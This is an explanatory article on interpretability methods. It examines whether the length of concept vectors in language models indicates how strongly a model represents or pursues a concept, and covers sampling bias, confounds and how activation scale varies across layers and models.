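# What vector magnitude can and cannot tell us about how strongly a model holds a concept

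## Concept vectors and the different meanings of "strength"

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. It processes the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for each token. This list is the token's activation at that layer. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the insides of such models, treat the activation as a vector, an arrow from the origin to a point in a space with one dimension for each number. They look for directions in this space that correspond to concepts such as positive sentiment, truth or refusal. A vector that represents one of these concepts is called a concept vector.

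Whether the length of a concept vector measures how strongly a model holds the concept depends on where the vector came from and on what "strongly" means. A longer vector for deception, for example, could be taken to mean that the model represents deception more strongly, attends to it more, or even pursues it more.

### Activations and the vectors researchers derive from them

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the token's embedding (its starting vector) and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads its input from this sum. The stream itself does no processing, and a layer's output stays in it unless a later layer removes it.

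Transformers normally rescale the residual stream before passing it to a layer. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation and applies learned multipliers. The variant in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) leaves out the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. With either method, doubling the whole activation barely changes the layer's input. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) compares this rescaling to setting an audio signal to a standard level.

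The other definitions are easier to follow with a numerical example, in which a network's activations have only two entries. Two polite requests produce the activations (4, 5) and (6, 3), and two blunt requests produce (1, 1) and (3, −1).

The norm of a vector, also called its length or magnitude, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norm of (4, 5) is √41, about 6.4, and the norm of (6, 3) is √45, about 6.7.

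The usual way to get a vector for politeness is to average each group and subtract the blunt average from the polite one. The polite average is (5, 4) and the blunt average is (2, 0), so the difference-in-means vector is (3, 4), which has a norm of 5. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* to find vectors for reasoning habits such as backtracking. The researcher decides what goes into the two groups. For instance, *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) sorts arguments into valid and invalid by the model's own answers rather than the correct ones, because it studies what the model treats as valid.

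Dividing (3, 4) by its norm gives (0.6, 0.8), a unit vector with the same direction and length 1. The projection of an activation onto that direction is a single signed number, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. The polite requests have projections of 6.4 and 6.0, and the blunt ones have projections of 1.4 and 1.0. The group averages are 6.2 and 1.2, and the gap between them is 5, the norm of the difference vector. The norm of a difference-in-means vector always equals the gap between the two groups' average projections onto its direction.

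Cosine similarity is the projection divided by the activation's norm, so it does not depend on length. It ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction). For (6, 3), it is about 0.89.

A linear probe is a classifier that reads a concept from activations. It multiplies each entry by a weight, adds a constant and treats a positive score as a yes. With weights (0.6, 0.8) and a constant of −3.7, the polite requests score 2.7 and 2.3 and the blunt ones −2.3 and −2.7. The weights also form a vector, with as many entries as an activation, so people draw it as an arrow in the same space. (A trained probe need not point the same way as the difference in means. It does here to keep the arithmetic short.)

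Steering means adding a multiple of a vector to the activations while the model runs. For example, adding (3, 4) to the blunt activation (3, −1) gives (6, 3), which is one of the polite activations. If the later layers respond to that direction, the output changes too.

### Intensity as scaling

This arithmetic rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which goes back to word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed near "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the hypothesis the form that most later work assumes. Each feature of the input has its own direction, W₁, W₂ and so on. When several features are active with values x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. Each x value is the strength of its feature. The paper also explains why a network might work this way. A neuron that matches a template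 fires more when the match is better, and a neuron in the next layer can pick up the result in one step.

In a July 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah, who co-wrote that paper, found the definition confusing because it combined the claim that every feature is one-dimensional with the claim that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah considers the second claim deeper. It means that the vectors of features present together add up ("composition as addition"), and that a more intense feature has a vector that is longer but points in the same direction ("intensity as scaling"). In Olah's picture, each meaning has a ray, points along the ray represent that meaning at different intensities, and a change of meaning is a change of angle.

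*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) prompted the note. The paper reports that the models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, so no single line holds all seven. Olah's version can still accommodate this arrangement, because the angle determines the day and the distance from the centre can express intensity.

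Length is an attractive measure if intensity is scaling. Each activation would then contain a component whose length is the concept's intensity, and the length of the difference-in-means vector should reflect it. Suppose the toy network came to express politeness twice as intensely, so that the polite average moved from (5, 4) to (8, 8) while the blunt average stayed the same. The difference vector would become (6, 8), and its norm would double from 5 to 10.

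However, Olah adds in the note that a bias can shift the zero point of all features, so distance from the origin is not the same as distance from "none of this concept". In the example, the blunt requests average 1.2 along the politeness direction, not 0. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) deals with this by choosing a baseline activation and measuring from there. With the blunt average as the baseline, the request at (6, 3) has a politeness coordinate of 4.8 instead of 6.0. Olah also doubts that any of these definitions will last, and Anthropic asked readers to treat the notes like remarks at a lab meeting.

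Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, lists scaling as one of several properties that a feature direction may or may not have. For things with a natural order, such as size or sentiment, moving along the direction changes the expressed feature smoothly, but the effect may saturate beyond some point. For categories with no order, such as animals or languages, Braun thinks magnitude may mean something else. In the "onion" representations found in small recurrent networks (an older design than the transformer), a vector's length helps determine which concept it represents, so the inner and outer shells stand for different things rather than more or less of one thing.

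Researchers haven't settled how generally the hypothesis holds, partly because they mean different things by it. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year alone, and found that a large share assume the hypothesis to justify a method. The claim that *all* features are linear has known counterexamples, but the weaker claim that *some* are is almost impossible to refute. Lee, Canby and colleagues propose that anyone who invokes the hypothesis should name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Lengths can still be compared if rotated copies of a representation count as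 the same, but not if unevenly stretched copies do too.

### Three lengths that are easy to confuse

The length of a whole activation reflects everything the token's vector carries, including topic, grammar, position in the text and politeness. In the example, (6, 3) is the longer of the two polite activations but has the smaller projection onto politeness. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports evidence that, in models with standard layer normalisation, this length encodes how deep a word sits in the sentence's grammatical tree. It also proposes, as a working hypothesis, that length modulates how intensively the model processes the token. Even if that is right, length does not measure any one concept.

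The length of a difference between group means describes two sets of texts, not any single text, and is measured in the units of the activations at that layer. Many researchers who steer models discard this length. Venhoff and colleagues rescale every vector to the length of the mean activation, so that vectors for different behaviours have comparable size. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) scales its concept vectors to length 1, then sets the length of the added vector as a multiple of the median activation norm over the tokens of nine sentences. "Strength" in such an experiment is a number the experimenter chooses, and here a setting of 4 adds a vector four times as long as a typical activation.

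The length of a probe's weight vector means something different again, because the weights are instructions for computing a score. Multiplying the toy probe's weights and constant by ten gives (6, 8) and −37. The vector is now ten times as long, but every request's score stays on the same side of zero and nothing in the network has changed.

### What "strongly held" can mean

"Strength" can mean how much of a concept is present in a particular input. The natural measure of this is the activation's projection onto the concept's direction, counted from a sensible baseline. Braun writes an activation as a part at right angles to the direction plus a multiple of the direction, and takes the multiple as the feature's strength. A norm could also measure this in principle, but only the norm of the part along the direction, which is the projection without its sign. What this magnitude measures depends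 on the concept. Beckmann and Queloz argue that for gradable properties like loudness or redness it tracks degree, so a high value may mean "very red". For an entity such as the Golden Gate Bridge, or a property that does not come in degrees, they read it as how much the input supports the concept or makes it salient for predicting the next token, so a high value may mean "very clearly about the bridge".

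A researcher may instead want to know how far apart two sets of inputs lie. The norm of the difference-in-means vector directly measures the distance between their averages. However, this result is about those two sets, and drawing a conclusion about the model from it requires further argument.

Strength can also mean how reliably the concept can be read off, which depends on how much the two groups overlap. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) calls a yes-or-no feature weakly linearly represented if there is some direction along which every input that has the feature scores higher than every input that lacks it. The paper's stricter definition requires a linear function that recovers the feature's value with small error on every input. If the polite requests in the toy data are moved to (11, 12) and (−1, −4), and the blunt ones to (8, 8) and (−4, −8), the averages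 are still (5, 4) and (2, 0), and the difference vector is still (3, 4) with norm 5. The polite projections become 16.2 and −3.8, and the blunt ones 11.2 and −8.8. All four points lie on one line and the groups alternate along it, so no linear probe can separate them. The norm of a difference between means does not depend on the spread within each group, so it cannot measure reliability by itself.

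Reliability also depends on how researchers define the concept. Lee and colleagues describe a study of a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white discs reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" in the same model reached 99 per cent.

Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, meaning that a linear function can find the concept in the activation, from its use, meaning that later layers rely on it to produce the output. Finding a concept in the activation therefore does not establish that the model uses it. To learn how much a concept changes behaviour, one has to intervene, for instance by steering, and observe the output. In steering, the norm of the added vector measures the size of the intervention. It could also measure the size of the effect on the output only if every added unit of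 norm, in every direction, had the same effect.

Last, "strongly" may refer to how hard the model pursues the concept as a goal. A model strongly committed to politeness, for example, presumably stays polite when the user is rude, when bluntness would finish the task sooner, or when an instruction conflicts with politeness. A vector's length is computed from activations on one set of texts, and nothing in its definition connects it to such a pattern of choices across many situations. A model that screens messages for fraud needs a clear representation of deceit, and may have a long vector for it, without tending to deceive. The norm could still correlate with pursuit in some models, but finding out would require an independent measure of pursuit.

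## How examples and sample size set the length of a difference-in-means vector

A researcher can change the length of a difference-in-means vector, without changing the model, by choosing different texts for the two groups or a different number of texts. This effect is easiest to see with paired examples, where each text with the concept is matched with one without it.

### Length times agreement

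Take n pairs. In each pair, subtract the activation of the text without the concept from the activation of the text with it. This gives n individual differences, Δ₁ to Δₙ, and their average is the difference-in-means vector v. The norm of v is its projection onto its own direction, and the projection of an average is the average of the projections. Each difference has a projection equal to its length times the cosine of its angle θᵢ with v, so

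‖v‖ = (1/n) Σ ‖Δᵢ‖ cos θᵢ

The vector's length is the average of each difference's length times its cosine with the vector. The vector has length 8 if every difference has length 10 and cosine 0.8, but also if every difference has length 20 and cosine 0.4. In the first case, the concept moves the activations in much the same way each time. In the second, it moves them twice as far, but most of the movement differs from pair to pair and cancels in the average.

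The average of the cosines is called directional agreement. Changing which examples are paired can change this average, but it doesn't change the difference-in-means vector. In the toy data from the previous section, pairing (4, 5) with (1, 1) and (6, 3) with (3, −1) gives the difference (3, 4) twice, with a cosine of 1 each time. Swapping the pairs gives the differences (1, 6) and (5, 2), which still average to (3, 4) but have cosines of 0.89 and 0.85 with it.

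Braun measured both factors on 36 datasets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each question has one answer that matches the behaviour and one that does not. Braun appended each answer separately, ran the text through Llama 2-7B-Chat, and recorded the layer 13 activation at the answer token. This gave 500 pairs of activations per dataset, and one difference per pair. Braun also ranked the datasets by steerability, the slope of a behavioural score against the steering multiplier.

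The more steerable datasets had longer individual differences on average, and the lengths also varied more. Braun then divided each individual length by the norm of that dataset's vector. The average of this ratio is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if all the differences point the same way. It was near 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. By the identity above, a ratio of 2 means the average cosine with the vector, weighted by the length of each difference, is 0.5, and a ratio above 4 means it is below 0.25. More than three quarters of the average individual length therefore cancels out in the least steerable datasets. When Braun divided by the average individual length instead of the vector's norm, the datasets no longer separated by steerability.

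The steerable behaviours have both longer individual differences and better agreement between them, and both make the mean vector longer. Braun focuses almost entirely on agreement and, in the discussion, calls the individual lengths similar across datasets, but the plot of raw lengths shows visibly higher averages for the steerable datasets. Longer vectors should also look more steerable in this setup because Braun steers by adding multiples of the raw vector, so the same multiplier produces a larger shift when the vector is longer.

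### What the contrast adds

If the two groups of texts differ in something besides the concept, the average difference includes that too. Suppose the contributions add, and the concept contributes a part of length 5 while a difference in topic contributes a part of length 12 at right angles to it. The vector then has length 13, mostly from topic. A confound can also shorten the vector if it points partly against the concept.

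According to *AutoLexSteer* (2026), positive and negative prompts often differ in ways that include length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), an example pair for formality contrasts a request for a professional email about quarterly performance with a request for a text to a friend about the quarter, which changes the medium and audience as well as the formality. The paper's example for truthfulness contrasts an accurate summary with invented details, which are arguably two different tasks.

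*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of a deliberately introduced confound. The paper takes ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorts the instructions into five topic groups. It compares two datasets of equal size, a balanced one with the natural mix of topics and a skewed one with about 90 per cent of its examples from a single topic. On the skewed data, the vector from the average of all class means to the concept's own mean had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, so the topic accounted for about 72 per cent of the vector's squared length. The steering score was 0.565 with the balanced data and 0.306 with the skewed data. Removing the topic component from the skewed vector raised its score to 0.583.

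A 90 per cent skew is severe, but a researcher who looked only at the norm would not have noticed it. Xenos and colleagues' method keeps the directions along which the target concept varies and discards those along which the other classes also vary. It reduced the cosine with the topic direction to 0.071 without topic labels, and the steering score was 0.543. The method needs several other classes for comparison.

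The choice of baseline changes the vector's length even when there is no confound. Xenos and colleagues measure from the average of all class means rather than from one neutral group. In the toy data, with polite and blunt as the only two classes, that average is (3.5, 2). The vector from there to the polite mean is (1.5, 2), so its norm is 2.5 instead of the 5 we get when measuring from the blunt mean. With ten classes, the vector is nine tenths as long as one measured from the average of the other nine.

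How extreme the prompts are also affects the vector's length. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, subtract a neutral baseline from sentences about a concept such as Paris. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) instead contrasts opposite poles, such as happy and sad. If neutral sentences lie halfway between happy and sad ones, the vector from sad to happy is twice as long as the vector from neutral to happy, even though the model represents happiness no more strongly.

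The text pairs in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* are a good example of how to keep other things fixed. For each concept, a language model supplied 100 subjects for a short template, which produces pairs like "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". The two sentences have the same subject, grammar and number of words, and differ only in the last word. An activation recorded at that word will also reflect any other difference between "happy" and "sad", such as how common each word is.

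The vector's length also depends on where in the text researchers record the activation. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses the final token of the prompt, while Xenos and colleagues average over all its tokens. Averaging dilutes a concept that only a few tokens express. If politeness shifts the activation by 10 at two tokens of a twenty-token request and not at the other eighteen, the average shift is 1. If the request had twenty more neutral tokens, the average would be 0.5. Text length can therefore change a vector's norm even when both groups contain texts of the same length.

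Recording at an answer token avoids this dilution, but the vector then also reflects which answer was given. If "Yes" matches the behaviour in every pair, the vector contains the whole difference between "Yes" and "No" activations, whatever the behaviour is. If "Yes" matches in three quarters of the pairs, half of that difference remains, because a quarter of the pairs cancel another quarter. In a balanced dataset, where "Yes" matches in half the pairs, the difference cancels out.

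The individual differences stay long, however, and still contain the part due to the answer token, which now points one way in half of the pairs and the opposite way in the rest. Some of the disagreement that Braun measured could come from this rather than from a scattered representation of the behaviour. The ratios of individual length to vector length are not enough to separate the two causes.

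Braun also compared different kinds of training prompt. Each prompt included the answer, an instruction that encourages or discourages the behaviour, five worked examples of the behaviour, or some combination of these. Seven combinations were possible, since leaving out all three would make the positive and negative prompts identical. Braun trained a vector on 250 pairs for each combination and each dataset, then tested all the vectors on questions in one standard format.

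Vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between prompt types from 0.07 to 0.86. Similarities ranged from 0.25 to 0.86 among prompts that included the answer and from 0.32 to 0.44 among those that did not. Braun attributes the low similarities between these two groups to the model having to do different things when it is about to answer and when it has just answered.

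Despite this, no prompt type clearly steered better than the others. Each type moved the score in the intended direction on average, but moved it the wrong way for between 29 and 43 per cent of test questions. A behaviour that steered well with one type usually steered well with the others, and for many pairs of types the correlation across datasets was above 0.8. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, take this as support for earlier evidence that steerability depends mainly on the dataset. A behaviour therefore has several difference-in-means vectors that work about equally well, and there is no obvious reason to treat the length of any one of them as the right one.

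Prompts with instructions also raise a problem for directional agreement. When the prompts had an instruction but no answer, the vector from just ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from all 500 in most datasets. The individual differences must therefore have agreed very well in direction, which by the identity makes the vector longer for any given individual length. But these vectors steered no better than the rest, probably because the instruction is itself a difference between the groups. If the same encouraging sentence opens every positive prompt, it adds a similar component to every pair, which raises agreement whether or not that component has much to do with the behaviour.

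### Sampling error makes vectors longer

Even a perfectly chosen contrast uses a limited number of texts, so their average differs slightly from the true average in every coordinate. Because a norm squares each coordinate, these errors add up rather than cancel.

Let δ be the true difference, meaning the vector that an unlimited supply of texts of the same kind would give. Let e₊ and e₋ be the errors in the averages of the two groups. The estimated vector is v = δ + e₊ − e₋. Call the covariance matrix of the activations with the concept Σ₊. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and its trace, tr(Σ₊), is the sum of those variances. Averaging n₊ independent texts divides each variance by n₊, so the expected squared length of e₊ is tr(Σ₊)/n₊. The same holds for the other group. Squaring out δ + e₊ − e₋ also produces cross terms, but these are zero on average, because the errors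 are zero on average and the groups are independent. What is left is

E‖v‖² = ‖δ‖² + tr(Σ₊)/n₊ + tr(Σ₋)/n₋

The last two terms are never negative, so sampling error lengthens the vector on average, whatever the concept.

Sampling noise can make the vector much longer than the true difference between the means. Suppose an activation has 4,096 coordinates, each with variance 1 in both groups, and the true difference has length 5. With 20 examples per group, the noise in each group's mean adds 4,096/20, or 204.8, to the expected squared length. The total is 25 + 409.6 = 434.6, and its square root is about 20.8.

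| Examples per group | True length | Typical measured length |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 20.8 |
| 500 | 5 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 0 | 20.2 |
| 500 | 0 | 4.0 |

With 20 examples per group, a concept that makes no difference gets a vector of length 20.2, nearly as long as the vector for a concept whose true length is 5. The error in each coordinate is typically about 0.3, while a difference of length 5 spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates is only 0.08 in each. The error also affects the vector's direction, whose cosine with the true direction is about 0.24 with 20 examples per group and 0.78 with 500. Estimating the length to within 5 per cent takes about 3,200 examples per group.

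In real activations, the coordinates have unequal variances and are correlated. The formula needs only the sum of the variances, so the correlations do not affect it, but a few outlier dimensions can supply much of that sum. With n pairs of examples, the two extra terms become one, the trace of the covariance matrix of the individual differences, divided by n. If the partners in each pair share a topic and a length, the subtraction removes the variation due to both, so good minimal pairs reduce sampling error as well as confounds.

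Braun's ratios allow a rough estimate of the bias in real data. If the individual differences are about four times as long as the vector, their squared length is about 16 times the vector's, so their scatter is about 15 times its squared length. With 500 pairs, this scatter makes the vector 1.5 per cent too long. With 20 pairs, it would make the vector about a third too long, or about 7 per cent too long if the ratio were 2. Small samples therefore exaggerate length most for the behaviours whose differences agree least, which reduces the apparent contrast between coherent and incoherent behaviours.

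Sample sizes in this range are not unusual. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* uses about 50 pairs per behaviour, and mentions that an influential early steering method uses the difference from a single pair. With one pair, directional agreement is 1 by definition, and the vector loses no length to averaging.

To test how many pairs are needed for a stable vector, Braun drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs from each dataset, 25 times at each size, and compared the resulting vectors with the vector from all 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. More steerable datasets needed fewer pairs to reach these levels. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs suffice for most datasets and used 250 by default.

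However, the subsets come from the same 500 pairs as the reference vector, so their vectors share some of its errors. Even if the differences were pure noise, a vector from 150 of the 500 pairs would have an expected cosine with the reference of roughly √(150/500), or 0.55. The formulas above give a rough correction for this overlap, which lowers a cosine of 0.95 at 150 pairs to about 0.91 against 500 fresh pairs. That direction is still fairly stable, so the overlap inflates the curves but doesn't overturn Braun's conclusion. The curves only measure direction, though, and a vector with nearly the right direction can still be noticeably too long.

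Braun and colleagues report that with 5 to 30 examples, vectors from the same prompt type varied so much that they obscured the differences between prompt types. With 200 to 500 examples, repeated draws gave vectors with cosine similarities above 0.99, although large draws from one dataset are likely to share examples, which could explain some of the similarity.

Directional agreement is also biased, because each difference is compared with an average that includes it. If all the differences have length 1, their directional agreement equals the length of their average. *Does a Shared Temperature Imply a Shared Angular Scale in Probabilistic Contrastive Learning?* (2026), which is about a method for training networks rather than steering, derives the expected square of this quantity as A² + (1 − A²)/n, where A is the value for an unlimited sample. Twenty unrelated differences, for which A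 is 0, would have an agreement of about 0.22. Comparing each difference with the average of the others removes its contribution to its own score.

### Removing the bias

The simplest precaution is to use equal sample sizes. If the texts are equally varied, a deception vector computed from 50 texts per group has ten times the squared error of a flattery vector computed from 500 per group, and may be longer for that reason alone. Equal sample sizes are not enough if one set of texts is more varied than the other. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2023), a paper on comparing patterns of brain activity, warns that unequal noise biases some distances more than others, which creates structure that is not in the brain.

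A label-shuffled null shows how long a vector would be if the labels meant nothing. The researcher shuffles the labels, recomputes the vector, and repeats this many times. In the example with 20 texts per group, the shuffled vectors would have lengths close to 20.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. A real vector of length 20.8 would usually stand out, even though sampling error accounts for nearly all of its squared length. Real activations vary in fewer independent directions, so the lengths of their shuffled vectors would be more spread out.

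*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) applies this test to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The paper uses the largest difference between group means on any single feature, rather than the norm. The true labels gave 31.55. The average over 200 shuffles was 1.43, and no shuffle reached the true value. The paper uses raw differences, without dividing by the spread, because the spread under random labels is mostly reconstruction noise, and dividing by it can make the shuffled scores higher than the real ones.

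For paired data, the usual version of the test flips the sign of each difference at random. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) show that the length of the mean of these sign-flipped differences concentrates around the root-mean-square length of the differences divided by √n. They used 128 pairs about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) on Qwen3-14B, so this length is about an eleventh of the length of a typical single difference. It is a useful baseline for judging the real vector's length.

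Sign-flipped vectors are less useful as a baseline for direction. Luo and colleagues found that a quarter of them had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector. The pairs varied strongly along the real vector's direction, and flipping the sign of a pair's difference leaves it on the same line. A researcher who rescales the flipped vectors to the real vector's length and steers with them is therefore often using something close to the original.

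A third remedy is to estimate the true length by splitting the texts into two independent halves, computing a difference-in-means vector from each, and taking their dot product. The sampling errors in the two halves are unrelated, so their product is zero on average, and the expected dot product equals ‖δ‖², the true squared length.

Neuroscientists have used this idea for years because they face the same problem when measuring how far apart two patterns of brain activity are. *Representational models* (Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte, 2017) describes a version called the crossnobis estimator. It first rescales the measurements to make the noise roughly equal and independent across channels, then takes the dot product of the pattern differences from separate parts of the data. If two patterns differ only by noise, its expected value is zero, whereas the ordinary distance is positive. *Duration-modulated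 neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls* uses the same correction when measuring how fast activity in a group of neurons changes, since random noise in the firing rates would otherwise make the change seem faster.

The corrected estimate is noisy when there are few texts. In the running example, 20 texts per group leave 10 for each half, and each half's vector has a length of about 29. The dot product of the two vectors averages the correct value, 25, but has a standard deviation of about 13. Averaging over many random splits reduces that to just under 10. With 500 texts per group, the standard deviation is about 0.8 even for a single split. With 20 texts per group, some estimates will be negative, although a true squared length cannot be. *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* points out that when the true distance is zero, the estimates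 should be distributed symmetrically around zero. Discarding the negative ones, or setting them to zero, would bring the bias back. A researcher who wants a length can take the square root of the estimate's absolute value and restore the sign, but the result is no longer exactly unbiased.

With paired examples there is no need to choose a split. Averaging the dot products of all the differences with one another, while leaving out each difference's product with itself, gives

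(n‖v‖² − average of ‖Δᵢ‖²) / (n − 1)

This also has an expected value of ‖δ‖², and needs only numbers that a researcher already has after computing the vector.

None of these methods removes a confound. If 90 per cent of the positive texts are about sport, both halves will contain the sport direction, and the dot product will include it as signal. The same goes for a template that appears in both halves. Related texts, such as variants of one prompt, should be kept in the same half.

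Separate data also guard against the inflation that comes from picking the best result out of many. Wu and colleagues looked for single neurons that respond selectively to a concept, and scored each neuron by the gap between the groups relative to the spread within each group. In a representative model, the score fell from about 6 on the data used to pick the neurons to about 2 on new data. For several concepts, the score on new data was lower than the score for made-up "pseudo-concepts". A researcher who tries many layers or prompt sets and reports the longest vector will run into the same problem.

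### One prompt against a hundred words

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses only one prompt per concept, so the sampling error in each vector could be large and cannot be estimated. The study adds concept vectors to the activations of Google's Gemma3-27B and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. For each of 500 concepts, such as bread, justice and orchids, the researchers record the activation at the last token of the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, then subtract the average activation for 100 unrelated nouns. The vectors have 5,376 coordinates and an average norm of 4,664, with a standard deviation of 982 across concepts.

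In the formula for the bias, this means n₋ = 100 and n₊ = 1. Error in the baseline is probably small. All 500 vectors share the baseline, so a large error would add the same component to each and make them point in similar directions, but their average cosine similarity is only 0.03. The single concept prompt is a more likely source of bias, because the vector also depends on how the prompt is worded, such as "Describe bread" or "What is bread?", and one prompt can't average out that variation. If wording accounted for half of the squared length of a vector with a norm of 4,664, the part that stays the same across wordings would have a norm of only about 3,300.

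The common template helps because subtracting the baseline removes any effect it has on all words alike. The resulting vector still reflects how the template interacts with the particular word, and everything else about the word, including how common it is and how many tokens it takes up. The spread of 982, about a fifth of the average, could reflect real differences between concepts, these incidental effects, or both. We can't tell which from the vectors alone, because each concept has only one prompt, so its data can't be split into halves for comparison.

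This hardly matters for most of the study, which is mainly about how the model detects an injection, not how strongly it represents each concept. It matters more for a side analysis of whether the norm predicts how often the model detects a concept. The rank correlation was −0.15, but changed to +0.16 after the researchers controlled for each vector's projection onto the direction that separates detected from undetected concepts. Length is clearly a poor predictor here. But noise in a measurement weakens its correlation with everything else, so the true lengths might predict detection somewhat better than the measured ones. Ten phrasings per concept would be enough to check for this noise, by comparing a vector from five of them with a vector from the other five.

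## Layers, model size and the missing unit of length

Suppose a researcher runs the same matched texts through two models, and the vector for deception has length 12 in one and 60 in the other. Activations have no common unit of length across models, so the difference does not show that the second model represents deception more strongly. Someone could edit the first model's weights to make all its activations five times as long without changing its outputs.

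### Rescaling a transformer without changing its outputs

Each transformer layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In most current models, a block normalises the residual stream, computes an output from the result and adds that output to the stream. If h₀ is a token's embedding and hₖ is its activation after block k, then

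hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Fₖ(Norm(hₖ₋₁))

where Fₖ is the block's computation. Now pick a positive number c. Multiply the embeddings by c, and do the same to the final weights and biases of every block, so that each block adds a vector c times as long.

1. The starting activation becomes c·h₀.
2. The first block normalises it. The root mean square of c·h₀ is also c times as large, so the division cancels c, as *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* proves. The block therefore works from the same input as before.
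3. Its final weights are c times as large, so it adds c·F₁ instead of F₁.
4. The new activation is c·h₀ + c·F₁, which is c·h₁. The same steps then apply to the next block, and to every block after it.
5. A last normalisation, just before the model computes its output scores, removes c again. The predictions are the same.

The match is not quite exact, because normalisation adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. Multiplying that constant by c² makes the match exact.

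The scaling has to cover everything that enters the stream. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that changing one block's weights alone changes the size of its contribution relative to the rest. In models that use one matrix for both embeddings and output scores, the last normalisation's learned parameters also have to shrink by a factor of c to compensate. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) uses a more general version of the argument, in which everything added to the stream can be rotated as well as scaled. Rotation does not affect length, so only the scaling matters here.

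Every difference-in-means vector also becomes c times as long. In the toy network from the first section, setting c = 2 moves the polite average to (10, 8) and the blunt average to (4, 0), so the difference vector becomes (6, 8), with norm 10. We got the same vector earlier by supposing that the network had come to express politeness twice as intensely. We therefore cannot tell from its length whether the representation really changed or only its scale did.

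Real models differ in scale. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) compared mean activation norms at five layers. Llama's were the smallest, and those of GPT-J and Pythia were 4.8 to 20.1 times as large. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) calls magnitude "close to free" when a model is running, but magnitude affects the gradients that update the weights during training. A model's final scale therefore depends partly on how it was trained. In small test models, *u-μP* (2024) found that the learning rate was the main setting affecting how large several internal quantities became.

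Rescaling a model's activations by a single common factor c preserves the ratios of vector lengths, both within a layer and between layers. If the deception vector at layer 20 is twice as long as the flattery vector there, this stays true for every c. Ratios between layers can change, however, if each layer has its own factor. *u-μP* proves that a network of this kind is equivalent to one that also shrinks the running stream a little at each addition, so that its length need not grow. In the simplest case, the activation after block k is divided by √(k + 1), and the final output is identical. Other positive factors would work too, one for each layer. How much longer a vector is at layer 30 than at layer 10 therefore depends partly on which of these equivalent networks is used.

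### Why activations grow with depth

In the usual transformer design, nothing shrinks the residual stream between additions. If 64 blocks each add a vector of length 1, all at right angles, the sum has length 8. The sum would be longer if the vectors were partly aligned, and would have length 64 if they all pointed the same way.

In many models, norms grow faster than this because later blocks add longer vectors. In 2023 measurements of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, activation norms rose by about 4.5 per cent per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. Some of this growth comes from the weights. When researchers fed random inputs of equal size to the feed-forward blocks, the outputs grew at about the same rate over layers 30 to 43. Their favoured explanation was that a block receives only the normalised stream, so adding something larger is easier than subtracting the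 right amount to erase what an earlier block added. In some GPT-Neo and Pythia models, however, norms fell in the later layers.

*SiameseNorm* (2026) also reports near-exponential growth and describes how it hampers training, since later blocks must learn ever larger outputs to affect the stream. Over the layers that *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) analysed, norms grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B and only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B.

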